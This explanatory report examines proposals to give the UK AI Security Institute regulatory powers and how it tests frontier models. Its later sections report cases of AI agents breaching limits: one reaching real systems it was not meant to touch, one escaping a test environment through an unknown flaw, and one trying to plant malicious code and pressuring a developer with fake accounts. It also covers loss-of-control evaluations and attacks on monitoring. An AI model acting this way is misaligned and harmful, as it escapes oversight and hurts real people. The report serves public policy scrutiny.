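# Turning the UK's AI testing body into a regulator of frontier AI models

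## The Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute and the UK's approach to AI rules

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, often before the public can use them, and advise ministers on the dangers they find. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023. Developers let the Institute test their models voluntarily. It has no legal power over them, so it cannot demand a model, order a company to fix a fault or delay a release. Proposals to change this go back to 2023, when one plan set out five steps for turning the Taskforce into a regulator. Other proposals would leave the testing body as it is and create a separate regulator.

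### Frontier models, evaluations and regulators

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop them. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does. Useful and harmful abilities tend to develop together. A model that gets better at writing software also gets better at helping someone attack it, and skill in biology raises similar worries about weapons.

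An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for testing. The first is misuse, where testers assess whether a model makes it meaningfully easier for a person to commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon. The second is harm to society, such as manipulation, biased output or damage to trust in institutions. The third is the safeguards themselves, which testers check by trying automated and hand-made attacks on the whole system or by examining one component closely. The fourth is loss of control, where testers look for an ability to deceive human operators, to make copies of itself or to adapt when people try to intervene.

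These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot easily show that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. DSIT warned in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of what a system can do or give assurance that safeguards work. A law that required a model to pass such tests before release would have the same weakness.

An adviser may know as much about a model as a regulator does, but it has less power to act on what it knows. A regulator applies rules that bind companies. It can investigate, usually with a legal right to demand documents and answers, and it can penalise a company that breaks the rules. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms and enforces the Online Safety Act, works this way. An adviser can do excellent research and give blunt warnings, but the recipients decide how to respond.

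### The 2023 white paper and what it left out

In March 2023, shortly before it set up the Taskforce, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy, often a step towards legislation), DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It left AI to sector regulators, the existing bodies that each oversee one field such as medicines, finance or communications, which were to apply five principles. An AI system should work safely and withstand attack, be explainable to a suitable degree, and treat people fairly. A person or organisation should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

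The scheme regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, explained in her foreword that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. Regulators who already understood a field would judge those risks best, and legislating too early could put undue burdens on business. DSIT ruled out a new AI regulator, and government officials would monitor how the scheme was working and scan for new risks.

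The principles also had no statutory footing. A body or set of rules has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament establishes it and sets out its duties and powers. Without one, ministers can create, change or drop it by their own decision. DSIT expected to legislate later for a fairly mild duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, but reserved the right not to if the scheme worked well enough without it. An Act can also give ministers power to make detailed rules later, known as secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend. This suits a technology that changes every few months, because a minister can update a technical threshold without taking a new Act through both Houses.

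DSIT acknowledged in its white paper that AI's uses "can cut across regulatory remits", and companies had complained about the resulting uncertainty. The department's sector-based approach suits tools with one purpose, such as a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's system for approving loans, which have obvious regulators. But no sector regulator's remit clearly covers the training of a frontier model or the decision to release it, because at that stage the model has no particular use. Their remits also don't clearly cover dangers that belong to no sector, such as a model that gives someone real help with a chemical weapon or one that escapes its operators' control.

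This is a gap in responsibility, although general law still applies to developers and a sector regulator can act when a model causes trouble in its field. In the worst cases, that may be too late. The regulator may also be dealing with a hospital or bank that bought the model and knows little about how the developer built it.

In November 2023 DSIT noted that developers of advanced AI lacked clear channels for sharing information with the government. Almost three years later, ministers were still only exploring whether cyber security law should address loss of control and how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Labour had kept the sector approach after winning power in 2024. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, cabinet ministers Kendall and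 Kyle asked 19 regulators to each publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on progress every year.

### From Taskforce to Institute

The government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million. "Foundation model" is another term for a large general-purpose model. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. In a progress report published on 7 September, he announced the body's new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

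Hogarth described "a start-up inside government" whose job was to build a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier. He argued that a neutral third party had to do the testing because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". The case for a public testing body is that a developer has a commercial interest in the results of its own safety tests, and in 2023 outsiders mostly could not check them.

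The state was poorly equipped to assess frontier AI models. DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, but when Hogarth arrived he found only one frontier AI researcher among them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's team had more than 50 years of collective experience in the field, some of it gained at DeepMind and Microsoft. His advisory board included AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and national security officials such as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

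Hogarth used "neutral" to mean independent of the companies. The Taskforce was not independent of ministers, because it was functionally part of DSIT. DSIT's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Many regulators are arm's-length bodies, which ministers fund and answer for but do not run day to day. Neither the Taskforce nor its successor has had that status.

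In November 2023, Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, and the Taskforce's work passed to a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and pass voluntarily shared information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. DSIT wrote, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

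DSIT's case for having the Institute goes somewhat beyond that modest role. The companies that made the leading models ran most evaluations of them internally, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge about weapons or security that only governments hold. These are good reasons for independent scrutiny, but they don't settle what should happen when it finds something alarming and the developer wants to release the model anyway. DSIT's answer in 2023 was that better evidence would lead companies and governments to better decisions.

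In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In his statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he linked its work to serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The Institute would test models from any country, whether or not they were openly available. Kyle added that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

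The Institute's official remit narrowed when it was renamed, although Kyle presented the new name as a better label for priorities the team had always had. The founding paper had put bias, discrimination and effects on democracy among the Institute's first evaluation priorities. Loss of control stayed within the remit, and Kyle cited Bengio's international review of AI safety on the possibility of risks from the models themselves. Some of the wider social research also continued. The AI Security Institute's website lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, along with cyber misuse, safeguards and the control of AI systems that do not behave as intended.

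Kyle could change the Institute's name and emphasis with a written statement, without a vote, because no Act defines what the Institute is for. A later minister could reverse the change, or close the Institute, in much the same way.

### The 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Ministers argued that technology policy belonged across government because technology is the foundation of every industry and public service. The change split responsibility for AI between departments. Citing a ministerial letter, Koopman (2026) reported that September in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business department had taken on AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while the culture department had taken on cyber security. A small number of policy areas had still not been assigned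 to a department nearly two months after DSIT was abolished.

The Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the official announcement of 22 July, transferred responsibility for the Institute to that department. The Institute's page on GOV.UK, the government's official site, also says "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office." The Institute's own website is out of date and still describes it as part of DSIT, even on the page for a letter that its directors sent in late November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

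Two days after the July announcement, the UK government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* named a different destination for the Institute, the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two accounts are compatible because the new office combines 10 Downing Street with the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Institute therefore belongs to the Cabinet Office and sits in the part of it closest to Burnham.

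Burnham also promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) slightly overstates his rank. As Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member. He serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Ball doubted how much of the scattered AI brief he would oversee from day to day, and warned that spreading AI policy across government could leave nobody in control of it. It is not yet settled which minister would answer for a future AI regulator.

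The new office also houses a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 Taskforce and does not test models. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI through public services. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it. Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce, now leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, formerly the Institute's chief technology officer, became both the Institute's vice-chair and the new Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The arrangement puts the people who test AI for dangers in the same office as the people who promote its use, which may give the testers more influence over strategy but also gives them less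 distance from a government with a strong interest in AI's success.

The Institute has the Prime Minister's attention. On 30 November 2026 Burnham quoted its directors' letter to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, and they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. In response, Burnham said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. His principles for the compact included independent verification of AI development (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

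Narayan had addressed the developers directly the month before, while the Institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models. He told them "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. Neither he nor the Institute had the legal power to make them comply.

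## The 2023 proposal to turn the Taskforce into a regulator in five steps

Apollo Research tests frontier models independently of the companies that build them. On 11 October 2023, three weeks before Sunak's summit, it published *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce*, a plan for gradually giving the Taskforce power over developers. The plan assumed that the UK would choose to regulate frontier models and proposed the Taskforce as the regulator.

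Companies look to regulators for guidelines and technical standards, but governments often lack the expertise to write them and depend on outsiders. Apollo Research thought the Taskforce was in a rare position because it had researchers who could design tests and, as part of government, could get those tests adopted.

### The five steps

Apollo proposed that the Taskforce start by coordinating the people who were beginning to test models. It would bring together companies, sector regulators and specialists in sensitive fields, and it would advise other governments. The Taskforce could do this without a new law. It would need staff whom outsiders respected and money to pay them, and it already had £100 million. Through this work, it would learn who could test what, which methods worked and which dangers nobody was studying, all of which a funder needs to know.

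As the next step, Apollo suggested open-ended research grants, along with contracts for narrower questions such as how to measure a model's hacking ability. Academics, charities and private companies would be eligible. Ministers could pay for this from an ordinary budget. The research would give officials better tests, and the money would help build a pool of outside testers whom a later regulator could hire.

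The third step, technical advice, would let the Taskforce begin to shape the law. Apollo wanted it to have a mandate to issue technical guidance for future rules and a role in the government's main decisions about evaluation. The guidance would also give a future inspector a standard to inspect against. Ministers could grant both the mandate and the role by themselves. But Apollo also wanted the government to have a legal duty to respond to the Taskforce's recommendations, for example by explaining how it would carry them out or why it rejected them. Only an Act of Parliament can create such a duty.

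Apollo then wanted the government to empower the Taskforce to review and inspect frontier models, starting with reviews and inspections that need the state's backing, in areas such as national security and biosecurity. The Taskforce would use what it had learned in its other work to decide which models to examine, and could contract outside specialists. Developers already agree to reviews, but compulsory inspections would need a statutory right to see the model and the records about it, with a penalty for obstruction. Apollo did not go into those details. Inspections produce findings about a particular model or company, which a licensing authority would need before it could grant or refuse permission.

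In the last step Apollo proposed, the Taskforce would license "private actors" on the government's behalf if a licensing scheme proved necessary. A licence has force only if an Act makes it unlawful to train, release or sell a model without one. Apollo did not specify which of these activities would require a licence, or whether each company or each model would need one.

Each step prepares for the next, but Apollo gave no dates or budgets, and no test for deciding when the Taskforce was ready to move on. The steps also differ greatly in what they require. The hub, the grants and the advice need only money and ministers' consent, while the duty to respond, compulsory inspections and licensing all need Parliament's approval.

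### The duty to respond and its climate model

Apollo took the duty to respond from the law on climate change. The *Climate Change Act 2008* sets binding limits on Britain's greenhouse gas emissions and requires an expert body, now called the Climate Change Committee, to advise on them. Under section 36, the Committee must report every year to Parliament and the devolved legislatures on how much progress the country has made towards the limits, how much more it needs to make, and whether it is likely to meet them.

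Section 37, in Part 2 of the Act (*The Committee on Climate Change*), requires the Secretary of State to respond to the points in the report. The minister must consult the devolved authorities on a draft, then lay the response before Parliament by 15 October of the same year. The minister can extend this deadline by an order, which stands unless Parliament objects.

Ministers have used that freedom more than once. One such order, *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023), extended the deadline to 31 October. The next year's order set it at 19 December, according to the certification company NQA (2024). The UK Government's reply to the 2022 report, *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023), reached Parliament on 30 March 2023, more than five months after the usual deadline.

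Ministers may also reject the advice. Section 37 obliges them only to respond, and it carries no penalty for a weak answer. The Act is stricter about carbon budgets, the caps on emissions for each five-year period. Ministers must take the Committee's advice into account before they propose a budget to Parliament, and if they choose a different level, they must publish their reasons. Apollo's version of the duty, which requires a plan or a reason for each piece of advice, is closer to this stricter rule.

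The courts also put some pressure on the government. In *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK*, Diski and Collington (2024) studied the Act for lessons that might apply to AI. They found that a government faces no sanction for missing its targets, but that the Act's legal duties let campaigners sue. In July 2022 campaigners won a High Court case over the government's plans for meeting the targets, and ministers published a revised strategy the following March. According to IEMA's *UK government warned of legal action for ignoring climate watchdog*, researchers at the London School of Economics had earlier warned that ministers who ignored the Committee's policy advice also risked a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

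An AI version of the duty would be weaker in court. The campaigners who won in 2022 relied on the emissions targets, and no Act sets a comparable target for AI safety. A judge could order ministers to reply to the testing body but would have little basis for deciding whether the reply was adequate.

The Climate Change Committee is also an arm's-length body, while the Taskforce was a team inside a department and the Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Civil servants normally advise ministers in private, so a duty to respond would have little effect unless the Institute had a legal right to publish its advice, or some separation from the ministers who receive it. The closest it has come to giving public advice is the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell in November 2026. The Prime Minister's office published the letter the day after it was dated, but Burnham could have kept it private.

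### How ministers have treated the Committee's advice

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's written replies to the Committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020. The researchers classified the replies to 592 of the reports' 700 recommendations as acceptances, rejections or non-committal answers. The government accepted 23%.

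*When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research by CAST, a British centre for climate and social science, reports that ministers rejected 47% of 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and gave non-committal answers to 31%. They rejected 49% of 108 recommendations on adapting to a warmer climate and gave non-committal answers to 24%. Dudley and colleagues put full acceptance at 2%, but it is unclear whether they mean 2% of the accepted recommendations (about three) or 2% of all of them (about twelve).

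These figures measure what ministers wrote. The researchers did not check whether ministers carried out the advice they had accepted, and had no comparison with similar advice that ministers were free to ignore. So a low acceptance rate does not prove that the duty failed, since ministers might have accepted even less without it. The government's own tally can look much better. In 2023 it said it was acting on 85% of the Committee's priority recommendations, but the Institution of Civil Engineers pointed out that it was doing so mainly through existing commitments.

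Ministers have been more willing to follow the Committee's advice on headline targets. In 2019 they followed its advice to change the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. In June 2026 they proposed a carbon budget for 2038 to 2042 at the level it had recommended, about 87% below 1990 emissions, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* records that Parliament approved it. The stricter duty to give reasons may have helped. But it is also easier for a minister to promise a cut for 2040 than to pay for better-insulated homes now, and Dudley and colleagues found that advice about buildings was among the least successful.

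The Committee's effect on Parliament is clearer. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the Committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. It found that all the major parties used the Committee's analysis, and that politicians drew on it to hold the government to account and to argue for more ambitious policy. It describes the Committee mainly as a "knowledge broker", a source of information policymakers trusted.

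A duty to respond would probably get the Institute a public answer to its warnings and give MPs better material for questioning ministers, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model.

Some patterns in the climate study would also count against an AI adviser. Recommendations on adaptation were nearly five times more likely to succeed if they repeated earlier ones, but a body warning about a model due for release next month would not have time to repeat its advice. Advice did worse when it contained numerical targets, which technical advice on AI would often need. Ministers were more likely to reject advice on cutting emissions if it went to a department without legal responsibility for climate change, and since July 2026 several departments have shared responsibility for AI.

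### National security, secrecy and incidents

Alongside the five steps, Apollo recommended that the Taskforce concentrate on national security and systemic risk, meaning failures that could spread through services such as energy and communications once these depend on AI. It wanted tests and demonstrations in biosecurity, cybersecurity, misinformation, psychological operations and political persuasion. The Taskforce could do this work because it had the necessary access and had security experts on its advisory board.

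Apollo also wanted the Taskforce to develop ways to intervene, and gave two examples. To prevent incidents, the Taskforce would set up a confidential process with AI companies and others to "screen and halt the publication of strategically sensitive information". It would also draw up plans with GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, for responding to incidents such as the illegal spread of a model.

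The screening process fits badly with a plan that leaves coercion until last. If screening were voluntary, the Taskforce could only ask a company to hold a paper back. There is a case for checking some research before publication, because a study of how far a model can help someone make a pathogen might also help that person. But a power to halt publication would allow censorship, and the Taskforce would use it in secret. Apollo did not define "strategically sensitive", name a legal basis or offer researchers an appeal.

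Government policy has since moved towards the focus that Apollo recommended. When Kyle renamed the Institute in 2025, the government said the Institute would work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The AI Security Institute has also continued to study persuasion, and has published a study in *Science* of how persuasive conversational AI can be.

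Incident planning took longer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about a series of incidents that summer involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents had accessed real systems they were not supposed to, and one had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. One incident happened at the Institute, which stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results.

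Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. He did not put the Institute in charge of either, and he announced no process for screening publications.

### Two other plans from 2023

The AI company Conjecture wanted the Taskforce to have much stronger powers, and not only at the end of a series of steps. The regulation section of its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published in July 2023, warned that passing the tests then available was not enough to certify a model as safe.

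Conjecture also argued that a ban on release comes too late. Once a model is trained, someone could leak or steal it, and the developer could use it internally or release it in another country. Conjecture wanted evaluators to test models at intervals during training, and the Taskforce to commit publicly to ending a training run if the model failed.

Companies wanting to operate in the UK would have to register large training runs in advance. The Taskforce would audit developers and track their use of computing power, using information from both developers and cloud providers. It would treat runs more strictly the more total computation they used, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Above a "Frontier Threshold", developers would face close monitoring, reporting requirements and regular audits. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", the law would prohibit runs by default, but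 the government could relax the ban given good evidence and a credible plan for controlling the system. The government could also lower both thresholds as algorithms became more efficient. Other regulators would deal with everything below the frontier.

This plan is much clearer than Apollo's about what should follow a bad test result. It would also have been hard for a new team to carry out. Ministers would have needed an Act to create the powers, and the Taskforce would have needed staff who could audit the world's leading AI companies when DSIT had almost nobody with experience of frontier research.

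In June, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, had taken a different approach in *A New National Purpose*, a report from the Tony Blair Institute (Blair and Hague, 2023). They proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would test advanced models, study how to control them and become the "brain" of both a UK and an international regulator. They expected AI regulation to remain a research problem, which would require regulators and researchers to work unusually closely together.

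Sentinel would be separate from the Taskforce, which Blair and Hague wanted to report directly to the prime minister. They cited Google DeepMind's earlier budget of roughly £1 billion a year as a reference point for Sentinel's funding, and thought it better not to fund the laboratory at all than to leave it too small to matter internationally. A technical expert would lead Sentinel, free from the usual civil service constraints.

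Sentinel's powers would depend on other countries. Developers might first pledge to share their code and other details of their models, and this could become a legal requirement if the scheme won international support. The proposal also suggested requiring developers to complete Sentinel's evaluations before supplying highly capable models to participating governments. As a condition of government purchases, this would need much less legislation than a general licence, but it would not cover sales to anyone else.

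Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to provide an international regulatory function within five years, by 2028. The Institute has become roughly the kind of national laboratory they described, but the international part of the plan has gone badly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, reports that the network of national institutes has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

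### Whether early steps lead to later ones

Apollo was right that a regulator needs competence before it uses some kinds of coercion. A regulator that cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one will tend to approve whatever companies submit, or make rules that miss the danger. Voluntary work has given the state much of the expertise it lacked in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting leading researchers despite lower pay. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, finds that developers trust the Institute enough to give it pre-release access that no other independent body has. Developers might have been less open with a new inspectorate.

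The history of the Climate Change Act offers some support for working in stages. Ministers set up the Committee in shadow form before Parliament passed the Act, and used its advice while the bill was going through. But eighteen years after the Act, the Committee is still a respected adviser with no power to compel anyone. The Conservatives' environment spokesperson had wanted it to set the legal targets itself. Diski and Collington link its limited role to political sensitivity about the cost of climate policy.

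The Institute has followed a similar path. Araujo, Fort and Guest found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers, and Britain's still has none. The British institute's success has not forced ministers to take the next step, and may have made it easier for them to wait. A minister can argue that a law is unnecessary while developers cooperate, but may worry that a law would drive developers away if they become less willing.

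In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing because he worried that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

A body in the Institute's position may also avoid asking for powers. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, its access depends on developers' goodwill, which it could damage by asking Parliament for a right to inspect them. The worry is plausible, but ministers' own choices are enough to explain the delay. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, still said in a written answer to Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that the government intended to legislate on the most powerful systems. In July, when an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers,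 Clark made no commitment and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

Delay is more harmful when the technology moves this fast. Narayan reported that since late 2024 frontier models had needed only five months to double the length of the cyber tasks they could be relied on to finish, more than a fivefold increase each year. A staged plan would be safer if Parliament passed the later powers at the outset and set in the Act when they would take effect, either on a fixed date or after a defined event such as a developer's refusal to give access. The testing body would still have time to learn, but the next step would no longer depend on a minister being willing to return to Parliament.

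Apollo also stood to gain from its own plan, because it is an evaluator and the plan would bring evaluators grants, contracts for reviews and perhaps a licensing system in which developers needed test results. A week earlier, Apollo had said in *The UK AI Safety Summit* that international commitments on testing would help "evaluators like Apollo Research" focus on the most dangerous models. It acknowledges in *Our current policy positions* that evaluations alone cannot assure a system's safety. Still, the plan relies heavily on evaluators and gives little guidance on how a regulator should decide when their evidence is inconclusive.

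Many of the powers that Apollo left to the later steps were still missing three years later. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. They included the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The table shows how far the government had taken each of Apollo's steps by December 2026.

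| Apollo's step | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Act as a hub for evaluation | Staff, money and outside recognition | Largely taken. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety charities use the Institute's tools and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. International joint testing has weakened. |
| Fund outside researchers | A grants budget and staff who can judge proposals | Taken. The AI Security Institute runs grant programmes. |
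| Give advice that government must answer | A mandate from ministers for the advice, and an Act for the duty to respond | Half taken. The Institute advises ministers, but no law obliges them to reply. |
| Carry out reviews and inspections | Expert staff, and a statutory right of access if a developer refuses | Taken only by consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists access powers among the gaps. |
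| License developers | An Act that prohibits specified activities without a licence | Not taken. Business Quarter reports that Reynolds opposes even compulsory testing. |

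## How the Institute tests models without legal powers

The Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Some agreements cover a company's models in general. The Institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". A memorandum between a government body and a company normally records what each side intends to do and is not legally enforceable. A developer can decline to sign one, or sign it and still withhold a particular model.

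### Access and time

Once a developer agrees to a test, it decides what the testers can use. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers normally work through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The model's parameters stay with the company. The Institute sometimes gets a model before the public does, or a version with different safeguards. A version with fewer safeguards is valuable because testers learn little about whether a model could help with a cyber-attack if it refuses to try.

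The developer can refuse to supply that version or give deeper access. The Institute often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples). Someone who stole the model's parameters could, and might find capabilities that the testers missed. Some companies have given more access. The Institute reports privileged access to developers' methods, and in July 2026 it described attacking frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to find weak points.

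No rule guarantees the Institute a minimum testing period, so the developer sets the testers' deadline when it chooses a release date. A single test may take only hours, but getting the best performance out of a model can take weeks, which a short deadline may not allow. In one experiment in the *Trends Report*, staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate.

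### Cyber tests

The simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later the figure was 50%, and in 2025 the Institute tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires ten years of experience. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, completed 73% of these expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

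A real attack involves many such steps in a row, so the Institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. The Last Ones imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network.

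The Institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

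| Range | Model | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed attempts |
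| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Models improved very quickly. When the Institute published its *Trends Report* a year earlier, they were still mostly failing the second and third of nine stages in one of its ranges. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model's quickest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

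The Institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results indicate what the models could do for someone who got past the safeguards, rather than how the public versions behave. Such filters usually run on the developer's servers, so testers need the developer's help to turn them off. OpenAI could have refused, in which case the Institute would have learned much less.

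Another problem is that no law obliges a developer to send the Institute later versions of a model it has tested. The Institute warned in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that these versions can change its estimates considerably. After publishing its pre-release results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, which solved The Last Ones twice as often and Cooling Tower for the first time.

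The Institute also cannot limit its cyber tests to models built for security work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the Institute's finding that models increasingly gain hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

### An incident during testing

The incident that Narayan reported to Parliament happened during a routine cyber test at the Institute in the summer of 2026. AI agents took what the Institute called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

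The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had the company's cyber filters disabled, which was standard in its cyber testing. The model therefore had not broken out of a sealed environment. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the Institute said that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but that it had not expected anything so severe.

In October the Institute described the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained. Before handing over a version of a model without safeguards, developers can fairly ask, given the incident, how the Institute will contain it. A testing body with a legal right to demand that version would also need a good answer.

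### Biology, chemistry and autonomy

The Institute begins its biology and chemistry tests with two sets of questions it wrote. Each set has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% on the biology set.

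The Institute has separately tested whether models help beginners, because a model that answers well may still be of little use to them. It asked people without specialist training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable procedure, compared with those who had only the internet. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9, but even the low end is a large effect. A written procedure is still some way from a weapon, because someone has to obtain the materials and do the work. The Institute has also reported from internal studies that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

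To assess autonomy, testers measure how much a model can do alone. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Newer models do far better. In May 2026 the Institute had only six cyber tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

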